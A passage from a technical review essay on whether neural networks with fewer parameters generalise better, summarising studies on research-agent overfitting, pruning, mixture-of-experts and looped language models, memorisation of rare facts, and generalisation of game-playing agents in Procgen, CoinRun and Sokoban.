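Bertran and colleagues then restricted what the explorer could learn from the validation set, telling it only whether each new model was the best so far. The explorer did at least as well on all eight datasets. With at most 50 attempts and seven improvements, only about 14 million possible histories could lead to the final model, so the validation set contributed at most about 24 bits. By the same reasoning as the Occam bound, with 5,000 validation examples, the final model's accuracy on new cases should be within 4.7 percentage points of its validation score. For a 32-token prompt drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the guarantee is much weaker, at about 20 points.

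The most convincing part of the study is an attempt to make the explanation fail. The researchers gave explorers direct access to the validation examples and told them to maximise the validation score by any means. In 38 of 102 cases, the validation score was more than 10 per cent better than the held-out score. A short prompt should not be able to pass on gains that came from memorised examples. Reproducers with 128-token prompts fell short of the explorer in all 38 of these cases, and in only 6 of the other 64. Such blatant overfitting is easier to detect than the subtle kind that might build up over months of ordinary work.

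On Amazon's research site, the summary of Roth's *Why don’t machine learning research agents overfit?* (2026) attributes the result to compressible models without enough space for memorisation. This explanation depends on the short list of choices that the agent made with the help of the validation set, rather than on a small network. The language model reproduced from 16 tokens had plenty of room to memorise, with 12 layers of width 768, which implies about 85 million parameters in those layers. The list was short partly because it could rely on the reader's extensive knowledge of machine learning, so its length again depends on the language of the description. Bertran and colleagues also acknowledge that an agent could have seen some of the validation data during its original training.

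Other research agents do overfit. In *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) found a substantial gap between validation and test results on machine learning competitions, and could narrow it by choosing the final model more carefully. An agent with a short strategy can still overfit, because if it picks the highest of many noisy scores, it will tend to pick one that is high by chance, especially if the validation set is small.

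### Limits on memory

Limits on what a model remembers while it works can also help. Thamma and Heilbron (2026) trained language models whose memory of earlier words fades, as a human reader's does. The models learned language better than ones with perfect memory of the text, but were worse at predicting how long people take to read each word. Zaharia (2026), in *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting*, reports that research agents become anchored to their past attempts and make fewer and smaller changes. A team of agents that periodically discarded everything except the best candidate did up to 15 per cent better than agents working in parallel and up to 39 per cent better than a single agent, though the second figure includes any benefit of using several agents. Both studies restricted the history available to the model, not how much its parameters could store.

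## What is lost when a model has too few parameters?

The case for small networks rests on the assumption that a network with too few parameters loses stored answers but keeps general rules. Researchers who test this on language models usually compare facts, such as names and dates, with skills, such as doing arithmetic or using a passage in the prompt. If models lose facts well before skills, the assumption is at least partly right. Losing facts still makes a language model less useful, because people ask it factual questions.

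### Facts disappear first from a trained model

Pruning shrinks a trained network by setting some of its weights to zero. In *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023) pruned four language models with 13 to 33 billion parameters, without retraining them. They measured how many weights they could remove before the models' average accuracy fell by more than 5 per cent of its original value.

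| Task | Source of the answer | Weights they could remove |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge questions | Parameters | 30–40% |
| Questions with a passage that contains the answer | Mainly the prompt | 50–60% |
| Questions with a passage that contradicts the real answer | Prompt | 70% |
| Working out an unfamiliar function from 32 examples | Prompt | 60–70% |

In the third task, the model has to give the false answer from the passage. One pruned model became 9.7 per cent more accurate at this, possibly because it had fewer memorised facts to override.

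Pruned networks were large while they learned, but the argument for small networks is about those that are small from the start. Jin and colleagues therefore also compared models from one family, each trained separately on the same amount of text. Going from 30 billion parameters to 13 billion reduced accuracy on general knowledge by more than 5 per cent. When given a passage to read, a model with 6.7 billion parameters stayed within 5 per cent of the largest model's accuracy.

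Jin and colleagues suggest that a model needs more parameters to store more facts, but can use one small mechanism to learn from any prompt. The maze table and the wall-following rule differ in the same way. But almost every document trains a language model to use nearby text, so these results may not apply to rarer skills.

### Extra storage without extra width

Removing parameters from an ordinary network reduces both what it can store and how much it computes. A mixture-of-experts model lets the two vary separately. Each layer contains several alternative blocks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. If a layer has 64 experts and the router picks two, the model can store information in all 64 but computes with only two at a time, so it has far more total parameters than active ones.

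Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture of Parrots*, trained mixture-of-experts models and ordinary ones to memorise phone books with up to 3 million entries. The largest book a model could recall with 90 per cent accuracy depended on its total number of parameters. A mixture-of-experts model with 42 million active parameters did better than an ordinary model with ten times as many.

In a second task, the models had to find the shortest path between two points in a network of 50 points. They were trained on a million such networks and tested on new ones. Extra experts made little difference to accuracy, which depended mainly on the number of active parameters.

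A mixture of experts can easily divide up a phone book, because each expert can hold some of the entries and the router only has to find the right expert. Jelassi and colleagues prove that this saves computation. To memorise n random yes-or-no labels for inputs of m numbers each, an ordinary model needs about n parameters, all of them active. A mixture of experts needs a similar total, but only about √(n × m) of them are active. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, a million labels for inputs of 100 numbers would take 10,000 active parameters instead of a million.

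Finding a path is harder to divide among experts. To decide whether two points share a neighbour, the model has to compare all the links of one with all the links of the other. A narrow layer can't pass on enough information for that comparison, and adding experts after that layer doesn't help.

Jelassi and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained models on about 63 billion tokens of ordinary text or mathematics. Performance on general knowledge depended on total parameters. On common sense and mathematics, mixture-of-experts models did worse than ordinary models with the same total. Above 159 million parameters, the mixture-of-experts models also had a larger gap in performance between mathematics problems from their training data and new ones, although each training problem was used only once.

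That gap somewhat supports the argument for small networks, since models with more storage relative to their width memorised more. But designers usually shrink a network by making it narrower, and the path problem requires width.

### Using the same layers again

A looped model applies the same layers several times, as the Tiny Recursive Model does with Sudokus. It therefore computes more without storing more, the opposite of a mixture of experts. Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, trained a single layer to add as many as 32 three-digit numbers. The layer got none of the 32-number sums right when applied once, but 99.6 per cent right when applied 12 times, almost as many as 12 separate layers.

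They then trained language models on 250 billion tokens. The largest had 24 layers and about a billion parameters. The table shows average scores on four kinds of task. "Tracing values" means answering questions such as "If a = 1, b = 2, c = a and d = b, what is d?"

| Layers | Recalling facts | Questions with a passage | Mathematics problems | Tracing values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24, used once | 11.2 | 33.9 | 29.3 | 47.5 |
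| 4, used once | 1.8 | 13.8 | 9.7 | 19.4 |
| 4, used six times | 6.7 | 26.2 | 24.8 | 56.9 |

Repeating the four layers recovered 52 per cent of the lost accuracy on facts and 77 per cent on mathematics. It also made the model better at tracing values than the full-sized one. The repeated layers may have made stored facts easier to retrieve, which could explain why accuracy on facts improved even if repeating layers adds no storage.

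Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, trained small models on invented biographies of up to 500,000 people, showing each biography 1,000 times. The models stored about two bits of information per parameter whether they applied their layers once or four times.

Their arithmetic test needed little storage but many steps. The models had to evaluate expressions with up to 24 operations, modulo 23, without writing down intermediate results. On the longest expressions, two layers applied once got 7.5 per cent right, and the same two layers applied six times got 78.0 per cent. Twelve separate layers got 34.8 per cent, despite doing as much computation with about six times as many layer parameters.

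This is one of the clearest cases of a network with fewer parameters learning a rule better. Zhu and colleagues suggest that sharing layers reduces the number of solutions training has to search, and that the remaining ones suit problems made of repeated steps. But the two-layer network without loops had just as few parameters and did very badly. The benefit came from how the looped network used its parameters, so removing parameters in another way might not produce it.

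Looping can also make a long search quicker. Zhu and colleagues prove that a one-layer looped transformer can determine whether a chain of facts connects two things, using a number of loops that grows with the logarithm of the chain's length. In each loop, the model joins the chains it has already found end to end, so their length can double each time, and ten loops are enough for about 1,000 links. The proof uses a simplified transformer, and real models may not learn this method. According to *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026), Kohli and colleagues found a staircase relation between the length of a chain and the number of loops a model needs to reach the right end.

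The division between facts and reasoning is less clear in another of Saunshi and colleagues' models, which had as many parameters as 12 ordinary layers but repeated only the middle ones. It scored 11.0 on facts, almost matching the full-sized model, and 28.3 on mathematics. When all 12 layers repeated, the model scored 9.3 on facts and 34.3 on mathematics. The effect on each skill therefore depends partly on which layers repeat.

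Saunshi and colleagues also got the benefits of looping without removing any parameters. They trained the full 24-layer model with a penalty that pushed each block of four layers to resemble the next. The penalty is a soft inductive bias of the kind Wilson recommends, since the layers can still differ where that helps. The mathematics score rose from 29.3 to 36.4 and the score for tracing values from 47.5 to 57.2, while the score for facts rose slightly, to 12.5. A weaker penalty reduced the score for tracing values to 42.5, so the method needs tuning.

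### Rare rules disappear too

The skills in these experiments are either common in ordinary text or the main thing the network trained on. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens to rules that are rare in the training data.

They start from a formula that describes how the error of language models usually falls with the number of parameters, N, and the amount of training data, D:

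error = L₀ + A / N^0.46 + B / D^0.51

Here L₀ is error that no model can remove, and A and B are constants. Adding data shrinks the last term but not the middle one. The middle term is about eight times as large for a model with a hundredth of the parameters, so that model might never match the larger one, even with unlimited data. Huang and colleagues use this argument only as motivation, because the formula may not hold with unlimited data. The formula also does not show what the smaller model would fail to learn.

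One analysis uses a simple network that learns several tasks at once. Each unit can represent one feature, a pattern in the input that helps with one of the tasks. The best network of a given size provably keeps the features with the highest utility. A feature's utility is its task's share of the training data multiplied by how much the feature reduces the error on that task.

Suppose task A makes up 95 per cent of the data and task B makes up 5 per cent. In each task, the first feature reduces the error by 1, the second by 1/4, the third by 1/9 and so on.

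| Rank | Feature | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, first | 0.95 |
| 2 | A, second | 0.24 |
| 3 | A, third | 0.11 |
| 4 | A, fourth | 0.059 |
| 5 | B, first | 0.050 |
| 6 | A, fifth | 0.038 |

When a network with four units trains on a common task and a rare one, task B, it uses all its units for the common task and learns nothing about B, however long it trains. With a fifth unit, it would remove 61 per cent of the error on B. The four-unit network could remove 87 per cent if it trained on B alone, so it is large enough to learn most of the rare task.

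During training, the loss of the rare task happens step by step:

1. A batch that contains the rare task moves the weights slightly towards solving it.
2. The following batches contain only common tasks. If the network still makes errors on those, training moves the weights again and undoes the earlier change.
3. By the time the rare task comes up again, the network has to start over.

A larger network reduces its error on the common tasks further than a small one does, so those tasks cause smaller changes to its weights. It therefore retains what it learned about the rare task until the next example of that task. Huang and colleagues call the small network's failure to do this an "update-and-forget loop".

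In one experiment, the network saw no examples of the rare task for up to 1,280 steps and then received all the missed examples together, so the task's share of the data stayed the same. Narrow networks learned something about the task but lost it before the next examples arrived, while wide networks kept more of what they had learned and added to it.

In the main experiment, Huang and colleagues trained language models of five sizes, from 4 million to 4 billion parameters, on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text. They mixed in two artificial tasks: clock addition and comparing two symbols according to a hidden order. Each task had 10,000 possible problems, half of them held out. They varied how often the problems appeared, from about 1,000 per batch to one every ten batches.

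Smaller models needed to see the tasks much more often than larger ones to learn them. The larger models also solved held-out problems, so they had learned more than the training answers. On clock addition, only the larger models grokked, and only when the task appeared often enough. The models learned comparison less well from 100 problems every 100 batches than from one problem in every batch.

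The smallest model, with 4 million parameters, could probably have memorised the tasks if it had trained on nothing else. At two bits per parameter, it can store about 8 million bits. The answers to the 5,000 training problems for clock addition contain about 33,000 bits, since each answer is one of 100 possibilities. However, most of the model's training was on predicting ordinary text.

Measurements inside the models fit this explanation. Huang and colleagues compared the changes that ordinary text made to a set of important weights with the changes that would have improved performance on the comparison task. In the 20-million-parameter model, the two often overlapped by chance, with an average similarity of 0.10 on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. In the billion-parameter model, the average was almost exactly zero.

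A small network keeps whatever reduces its error most across the training data, which favours common things over rare ones. A common fact can therefore outlast an exact rule that the model seldom needs. These results contradict the assumption that a small network keeps rules and gives up everything else. For example, a maze agent with too few parameters might remember the way out of a maze it trains on every day but never learn how to get away from a free-standing block of wall, if only one training maze in 1,000 has such a block.

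This also explains why Jin and colleagues found that facts disappeared first. Each fact is useful in only a few documents, while reading the prompt is useful in nearly all of them.

Minimum description length would also drop a rule that covers too few cases, but it would keep the rule once enough cases had built up, even if they were a tiny share of the data. The four-unit network never starts to keep such a rule, because what it learns depends on each task's share of the data, and more data don't change those shares.

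Huang and colleagues did not test larger models or small models trained for much longer than usual, and they inserted only two artificial tasks into the text. They suggest that including more examples of a rare task may be a cheaper way to teach it than building a larger model.

### Why a single example can be worth storing

The computer scientist Vitaly Feldman has argued that a model must memorise some training cases to reach the best accuracy on new ones. He counts a case as memorised if the model gets it right only because it was in the training data. What the model stores may still help with new cases that resemble the memorised one.

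Suppose somebody collects 10,000 labelled photographs of animals. Common species account for 80 per cent of them, and 2,000 rare species account for the other 20 per cent. Each rare species has a 1 in 10,000 chance of appearing in any given photograph.

On average, 736 of the rare species will appear exactly once in the collection. Together they will account for about 7.4 per cent of new photographs. A model that stores those 736 examples could recognise many of the new photographs of these species, while one that keeps only patterns supported by several examples would mostly get them wrong and could lose up to 7.4 percentage points of accuracy.

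Some photographs that look unique may be mislabelled, or may show something so unusual that it will never appear again. Storing those is useless, but with one example of each, the model can't tell them apart from photographs of rare species. Feldman argues that the model should often store all of these photographs, because the useful ones make up for the rest.

A model with too few parameters is likely to lose these single examples, since each one contributes so little to the training error. Pruned image networks show this pattern. According to Jin and colleagues, Sara Hooker and others found in 2019 and 2020 that pruning may particularly harm categories with few examples. Overall accuracy does not reveal this damage, because rare categories contribute so little to the average.

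But researchers also found in 2022 that pruning reduces the harm that wrong labels do to performance on new cases. Whether pruning helps or hurts depends on how many of the unusual training cases are errors and how many are rare but real.

### A rule and its exceptions in one network

In *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, Gabriele Farné, Fabrizio Boncoraglio and Lenka Zdeborová study a problem that requires both memorisation and generalisation. Each training case is a list of random numbers with a yes-or-no label. Most labels follow a hidden rule, which multiplies each number by a fixed weight and gives "yes" if the total is positive. The rest are set by coin flip and stand for facts. The training data does not show which labels are which.

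The researchers score the model on how well it applies the rule to new cases and recalls the coin-flip labels of old ones. If 20 per cent of the labels are coin flips, half of those will agree with the rule by chance, so only 10 per cent of all labels contradict it. A model that followed the rule perfectly and stored nothing else would get half of the coin-flip labels wrong.

A model needs enough parameters to fit both the rule and the facts, but how it uses them also matters. A much simpler calculation shows why. Suppose a model's prediction for training case i is

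prediction = w + s × cᵢ

The number w applies to every case, old or new. The correction cᵢ applies only to case i, and the design of the model fixes s, which determines how strongly corrections act. Training minimises the squared error plus λ × (w² + the sum of all the cᵢ²). There are ten cases, nine with the answer +1 and one exception with the answer −1. The best value of w is then

w = 8 / (10 + s² + λ)

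| s² | Penalty λ | Prediction for a new case | Prediction for the exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | almost 0 | 0.5 | −1 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

All three models make the same prediction for new cases, because w depends only on the sum of s² and λ. But the first reproduces the exception exactly, the second barely gets its sign right, and the third gets it wrong. A penalty can therefore erase a fact without improving the rule, if the model's design could have protected the rule in another way. In a model with no room for individual corrections, s is zero and the exception is lost whatever the penalty.

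Farné and colleagues analyse models with many inputs, where the coin flips can distort the weights that represent the rule. A penalty above zero can then improve accuracy on the rule but makes recall worse. For kernel ridge regression, a standard method, they find many designs can reach the best possible accuracy on the rule with a well-chosen penalty, but far fewer can do so while also recalling every fact.

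In a version of the problem built from CIFAR-10 photographs, the conflict remained for models with fixed features but was much weaker with features that deeper networks had learned. This suggests that a large network with good features may not have to give up much of either the rule or the facts. The result also shows a risk in using weight decay to remove memorised answers, since some may be facts worth keeping.

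### Keeping the facts somewhere else

Storing facts outside the main network also saves parameters. Jin and colleagues recommend having a separate system find relevant documents and put them in the prompt, because smaller models are still good at using text in the prompt.

The store can also be part of the model. DeepSeek's Engram (2026) adds a large table that maps short runs of tokens to stored lists of numbers, so the model can look up a familiar name or phrase instead of reconstructing it over several layers. *Adaptive Loops and Memory in Transformers* (2026) combines looping with a simpler kind of added memory. Looping alone improved mathematics but did little for common-sense questions that depend on knowledge of the world, and adding memory helped with those questions. The results are preliminary, and the mathematics test measured how well the models predicted text, not how many answers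 they got right.

In 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy proposed taking this separation much further. He described a "cognitive core", a model with a few billion parameters that would give up most encyclopaedic knowledge in return for greater ability, and would look up facts as needed.

Some looped models have performed about as well as models with more parameters. Zhu and colleagues trained two on 7.7 trillion tokens, with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, and found that they matched ordinary models of 4 and 8 billion on most tests. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) describes a newer example, HRM-Text, which has a billion parameters and cost about $1,500 to train. On reasoning tests, it is competitive with open models that have two to seven times as many parameters. The models compared were trained on different data, so the design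 may not fully explain these results. The larger models were also still fairly small, so the results don't show that a small core could match the largest models.

A model that looks things up still needs some knowledge to detect that a fact is missing and choose what to search for. Rare skills may be harder to replace than facts. A document can supply a date, but an explanation of an unfamiliar method helps only if the model can apply it. Huang and colleagues' results suggest that a small model trained on ordinary text would lack many rare skills, although it might learn them from data with more examples. The developers of a cognitive core would therefore have to decide in advance which rare skills it needed.

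## Do smaller agents learn more general policies?

Since 2018, researchers have compared agents of different designs and sizes in several video games, and the larger agents have usually done better on levels they had never played. If limited capacity pushes agents towards general rules, we would expect the opposite.

As with the mazes, a program generates the levels. The researchers train an agent on a fixed set of them (for example, 500) and test it on new levels from the same distribution.

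Before that, most researchers tested agents on the levels they had practised. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2020) showed how misleading this can be. Its agents played levels in a fixed order, much as in the Atari games that were then the standard test. They moved to the next level when they finished one and started again from the first when they failed. In most games the agents became competent at the first several levels, but when the researchers switched to random sequences of levels, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

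### CoinRun

In CoinRun, an agent runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin at the far right of each level. Cobbe and colleagues compared two networks, one with three convolutional layers and one with 15. These layers apply the same small filters across the whole picture. Both networks played for 256 million steps, regardless of how many levels they had to practise on. The table shows their average scores out of 100.

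| Training levels | 3 layers, training | 3 layers, new levels | 15 layers, training | 15 layers, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 2,000 | 92.7 | 75.6 | 97.8 | 90.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

With 100 levels, the two networks memorised equally well and did equally badly on new levels. With 500 or more, the deeper network was clearly better on new levels. A still larger network, with more layers and twice as many filters in each, did better again, but beyond that size the researchers saw diminishing returns. (The coin is always at the right-hand end, so even a perfect score on new levels doesn't show that an agent has learned to look for coins.)

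In training, the three-layer network scored 97.9 with 500 levels but only 90.9 when every level was new and there was nothing to memorise. So with 500 levels it had probably memorised some that it could not have solved by general skill. The deeper network had much less to gain from memorising, because it could already score 98 through general skill. Contrary to the argument for small networks, a network that is too weak to learn a good general policy has more left to memorise, provided it has the capacity.

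The three-layer network was weaker than the 15-layer one but had nearly as many parameters. Trumpp, Schäfftlein and colleagues (2025), in *Impoola*, count 626,256 parameters in the 15-layer network, and the three-layer network has about 600,000 with its usual layer sizes. The two differ in depth and computation, with the deeper network doing roughly eight times as many multiplications per image. The main CoinRun comparison therefore doesn't really test the effect of parameter count, although the still larger network did have more parameters.

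Cobbe and colleagues also tried other ways to improve the 15-layer design's results on new levels after training on 500. Dropout narrowed the gap, but less than penalising large weights did. Covering random parts of the picture with coloured rectangles helped, as did batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network using averages over many examples. Combining the weight penalty, the rectangles and batch normalisation worked only slightly better than using one of them, so they may all address much the same problem.

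Randomness in the agent's actions helped more than any of these. One version sometimes replaced the agent's chosen action with a random one, and another rewarded the agent during training for varying its actions. A memorised sequence of moves is less useful when the agent keeps ending up in slightly different places. But Zhang and colleagues had found that similar randomness often failed to prevent memorisation in their mazes, so the benefit probably depends on the game.

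### Sixteen games and up to 100,000 levels

In 2020, Cobbe and colleagues introduced Procgen, a collection of 16 games that includes CoinRun. They trained agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels of each game. The agents overfitted to small sets in almost every game, and in some games the gap between training and test performance closed only with about 10,000 levels.

That is more levels than these networks should be able to memorise completely. Under the assumptions of the earlier calculation for a game agent, a network with 626,256 parameters can store about 1,600 levels at two bits per parameter. The estimate is crude, but it suggests that agents keep memorising part of their training set even after it becomes too large to memorise in full, as Zhang and colleagues' agents did with their coin-flip labels.

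Training on more levels can also raise the training score, which suggests that agents do more than memorise answers. In a variant of CoinRun with several coins to collect, the average training score fell from 14.0 with 100 levels to 10.4 with 1,600, then rose to 15.2 with 409,600. Cobbe and colleagues attribute the rise to an accidental curriculum, because a large set contains levels of every difficulty and skills learned on the easier ones help with the harder ones.

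The researchers trained agents on 500 levels of each game and multiplied the number of filters in every layer of the 15-layer network by 1, 2 or 4. The wider networks learned faster and did better on new levels, with larger gains in some games than in others. A three-layer network almost completely failed to train.

Doubling the number of filters gives the network 1,441,680 parameters, 2.3 times the original, and quadrupling it gives about 3.7 million. Cobbe and colleagues note that the number of parameters grows roughly with the square of the number of filters. This is true of the convolutional layers, where each filter has a weight for every filter in the layer before, but most of the parameters are in a final layer that only doubles when the filters double. The three-layer network has about as many parameters as the narrowest of the others, so its failure is better evidence about its design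 than about its size.

### Sokoban

The largest difference in favour of a bigger network comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. A box pushed into a corner is stuck, so one wrong move can make a level unsolvable. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained networks made of recurrent modules. The larger network had three modules and ran them three times before each move, while the smaller one had a single module and ran it once.

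The researchers trained both networks on 1,000, 10,000 and 900,000 levels. In every case the larger one solved more new levels and had a smaller generalisation gap. With 10,000 levels, its gap was 6.5 percentage points, compared with 33.5 for the smaller network. The larger network also did better on a different distribution of levels. Both had trained with four boxes, and when the researchers tested them with seven, the larger network's success rate fell by 3.5 per cent and the smaller one's by 18.5.

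Guez and colleagues suggest that the larger network had learned a general procedure for working out solutions, a form of planning, and could apply it to levels it had never seen. The argument for small networks predicts instead that a larger network would generalise less well. Guez and colleagues conclude that the network's design and the nature of the data matter more than simple measures of the network's complexity.

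However, both networks were probably large enough to store the table. A level lasts at most 120 moves, and each move is one of five actions, so the moves for 10,000 levels take at most 2.8 million bits. At two bits per parameter, the smaller network could store 3.5 million bits. Even the smallest Procgen network could store the table for 500 levels about three times over. These results contradict the idea that extra capacity makes an agent memorise more, but they don't show what would happen to an agent whose network was too small for the table.

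The training sets of 900,000 levels come closer to showing that. Even if each solution took only 20 moves, the table would need about 42 million bits, ten times what the larger network could hold. So neither network could rely on memorising solutions, yet the larger one still did better.

### Parameters or computation?

The larger Sokoban network had only 17 per cent more parameters than the smaller one (2.04 million compared with 1.75 million), but it did about three times as much computation for each move, so its advantage might have little to do with parameters. Guez and colleagues separated the effects of parameters and computation by arranging nine module steps in different ways. As in the looped models, repeating a module adds computation but no parameters.

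| Separate modules | Repeats | Parameters | Result on new levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1.75 million | Less effective than three modules repeated three times |
| 3 | 3 | 2.04 million | Solved 99% |
| 9 | 1 | about 2.9 million | Slower at first, similar in the end |

All three arrangements do nearly the same amount of computation, and the one with the fewest parameters did worst. On a harder set of levels, the network with nine separate modules eventually solved 94 per cent, compared with 91.5 for three modules repeated three times. Extra parameters therefore helped when computation was held constant, with no visible harm. In Zhu and colleagues' arithmetic test, by contrast, two layers repeated six times beat 12 separate ones. The results may differ because the arithmetic task repeats a single kind of step, while a Sokoban player has to do several different things. The nine-step comparison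 used the full training set, so it can't show whether parameters or computation narrowed the gap with 10,000 levels.

The number of parameters predicts very little when the networks being compared have entirely different designs. The figures below are for new levels after a billion training steps.

| Design | Parameters | New levels solved |
|---|---|---|
| Three recurrent modules, repeated three times | 2.04 million | 99% |
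| Plain convolutional network | 2.09 million | 92% |
| Recurrent network that ignores the layout of the picture | 2.15 million | 74% |
| Residual network (a deep convolutional design) | 52.6 million | 96% |

Three networks of about 2 million parameters range from 74 to 99 per cent, and a network 25 times as large falls within that range. Size is therefore one of the less important settings for a designer to change.

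### Agents collect their own data

A larger network could also generalise better because it plays better during training and so reaches positions that a weaker one never does. In Sokoban, networks trained on only 1,000 levels solved a smaller share of their own training levels than networks trained on more levels did. Guez and colleagues explain that an agent can memorise a solution only if it has found one, and that a small set may lack the easier levels that would help it start learning.

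To test how much differences in experience mattered, the researchers trained the same two networks to copy an expert's moves, so that both learned from the expert's play instead of their own. The networks made similar numbers of errors on small training sets, but the larger one was again better at predicting the expert's moves on new levels. Differences in experience therefore don't fully explain the larger network's advantage.

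Jesson and Jiang (2024), in *Improving Generalization on the ProcGen Benchmark with Simple Architectural Changes and Scale*, suspect that an agent's data often limit how much it can gain from a larger model. They took an agent designed to explore more and added filters that work across time and a memory of recent frames. This improved its results on new Procgen levels, and doubling the number of filters and frames improved them further. The average score rose from 0.43 for the original agent to 0.70 for the largest, where 1 is roughly the best possible. But the first change did not help an agent trained with PPO, the standard method in most of these experiments, and it worsened results on some games. They suggest that PPO agents collect too little new information, and that larger models are more prone to memorise repetitive data.

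That hypothesis remains untested. Jesson and Jiang changed the network's width and the number of frames together, and they did not try a wider network with PPO. Cobbe and colleagues did try a wider network with PPO and found that it helped.

Agents may also memorise because of what they have to predict. Many learn to estimate the future reward from each situation, using their own earlier estimates as part of the training target. Early in training these targets have little structure, so similar situations may have quite different targets. Lyle (2022), in *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics*, argues that this makes agents prone to memorisation, and proposes distillation as a remedy, in which a fresh network learns to copy the finished agent and never has to fit the early targets. The fresh network would not need to be smaller.

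### Where the parameters are

The size experiments on CoinRun, Procgen and Sokoban date from 2018 to 2020. More recent tests on new levels suggest that extra parameters help in some parts of a network and hurt in others.

In the standard Procgen network, each filter in the last convolutional layer produces an 8-by-8 grid of values, and the next layer connects every value to 256 units. With doubled filters there are 64 grids, so this next layer has 64 × 64 × 256 weights, just over a million, or 73 per cent of the network's parameters. Trumpp and colleagues noticed that these weights might be unnecessary when a programming mistake removed nearly all of them and the agent still played well. Their alternative, Impoola, replaces each grid with its average, which leaves 64 × 256 weights in the layer and cuts the whole network from 1,441,680 parameters to 409,488.

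After training on 200 easy levels of each game, the two designs did almost equally well on those levels, but Impoola, the much smaller network, did better on new ones. This result is consistent with the argument for small networks.

Impoola's advantage probably doesn't come from a shortage of capacity. On the same assumptions as before, the table for 200 levels takes about 156,000 bits, and Impoola could hold about 800,000. It also did better when every training level was new, so its advantage can't come only from memorising less. Widening the network improved it too, and the largest Impoola network scored 17 per cent higher than the largest standard one, with 35 per cent fewer parameters. The averaging reduces the number of parameters, but the researchers think it helps mainly through an inductive bias, by making the network less sensitive to where things are on the screen. The gains were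 largest in games where the view does not follow the agent, so the same object can appear anywhere.

In a follow-up, *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization*, Trumpp, Çağatan and colleagues (2026) trained both designs on all 16 games with higher-resolution images. Increasing the image width from 64 to 112 pixels triples the number of weights in the standard network's large layer, from 2.1 million to 6.4 million in the widest version, but doesn't change Impoola's parameter count. The two designs take the same time to train because the large layer needs very little computation, so comparing them is a fairly clean test of extra parameters without extra computation.

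Most agents scored about 0.9 on their training levels. On new levels, Impoola improved steadily as the pictures got sharper and reached 0.67 in its widest version, while the standard design peaked at 0.53 with slightly sharper pictures and then declined. Shrinking the large layer in other ways also helped the standard network. But wider convolutional layers generally improved both designs. Wider layers also add computation, so the benefit could come from either the larger size or the extra computation.

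### Pruned networks and simpler functions

Obando-Ceron, Courville and Castro (*In value-based deep reinforcement learning, a pruned network is a good network*, 2024) studied agents that estimate the value of each action and pick the best. They gradually pruned the smallest weights during training until most weights were gone. The pruned agents outperformed dense ones, and larger networks gained more. Obando-Ceron and colleagues argue that agents normally make poor use of their parameters.

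These studies mostly measure how well an agent plays the game it trained on, so they provide little evidence about performance on new levels. They also don't support starting with a small network. In *Online Training and Pruning of Deep Reinforcement Learning Networks*, Guenter and Sideris (2025) cut the networks controlling simulated robots to 40 per cent of their original size during training, with little loss of performance. Pruning a large network produced better agents than training one of the smaller size from scratch, which suggests that performance doesn't depend only on the number of parameters in the finished network.

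Large networks sometimes do worse than small ones in reinforcement learning, but one layer may again be the cause. *Mind the GAP! The Challenges of Scale in Pixel-based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) widened agents' networks by up to eight times, mostly on Atari games. Enlarging only the connection between the convolutional layers and the rest of the network reduced performance about as much as enlarging everything. The paper's explanation is that agents need a small, well-organised bottleneck at that point. Keeping that connection small may therefore allow the rest of the network to grow.

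*SimBa* (2024) describes a network design with a built-in preference for simple functions. This preference resembles the soft inductive bias that Wilson recommends. The experiments used agents that control simulated humanoids, with networks ranging from 100,000 to 17 million parameters. Performance rose consistently with network size with the SimBa design, but not with the standard design. These results are weaker evidence about generalisation, because the experiments measured performance on the tasks the agents had trained on.

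### Agents that do no better than chance

Comparisons of agents of different sizes usually use the score on new levels or the generalisation gap, and both can be hard to interpret without knowing what random play would score. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, measured random play's score in eight Procgen games. In Heist, where the agent collects keys to reach a gem, agents trained on 200 levels completed about 29 per cent of new levels, while random play completed about 32 per cent. Longer training, with some other settings changed, raised the score on training levels from 4.4 to 6.9 out of 10, but the score on new levels stayed at 3.0, no better than random.

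How an agent picks its actions can matter just as much. A trained policy gives each action a probability, and the tester can either sample an action from those probabilities or always take the most likely one. In the game Miner, the same trained agents scored 5.9 on new levels with sampling and 0.6 when they always took the most likely action, compared with 1.2 for random play. Of the 11 published Procgen programs that tested agents on new levels, nine did not explicitly set the method where they ran the test.

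Keshari compared two network designs and did not vary their size. He also trained most of his agents for only 8 million steps, about a third of the usual number for easy levels. But the Heist result matters for interpreting experiments that do vary size. If a larger network plays its training levels better than a smaller one, and neither beats random play on new levels, the larger network will have a larger gap between training and new levels, even though the smaller one has not learned a more general policy.

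## Does a compact policy have to be one that plans or pursues a goal?

An agent can get out of a maze by following the right-hand rule, without predicting where any turn will lead. The rule doesn't describe the exit, so an agent that follows it isn't pursuing a goal in any useful sense. Another agent might look at the whole maze, try out routes internally and choose one that reaches the exit. Both policies are compact and work in new mazes, so a preference for compact policies could lead to either.

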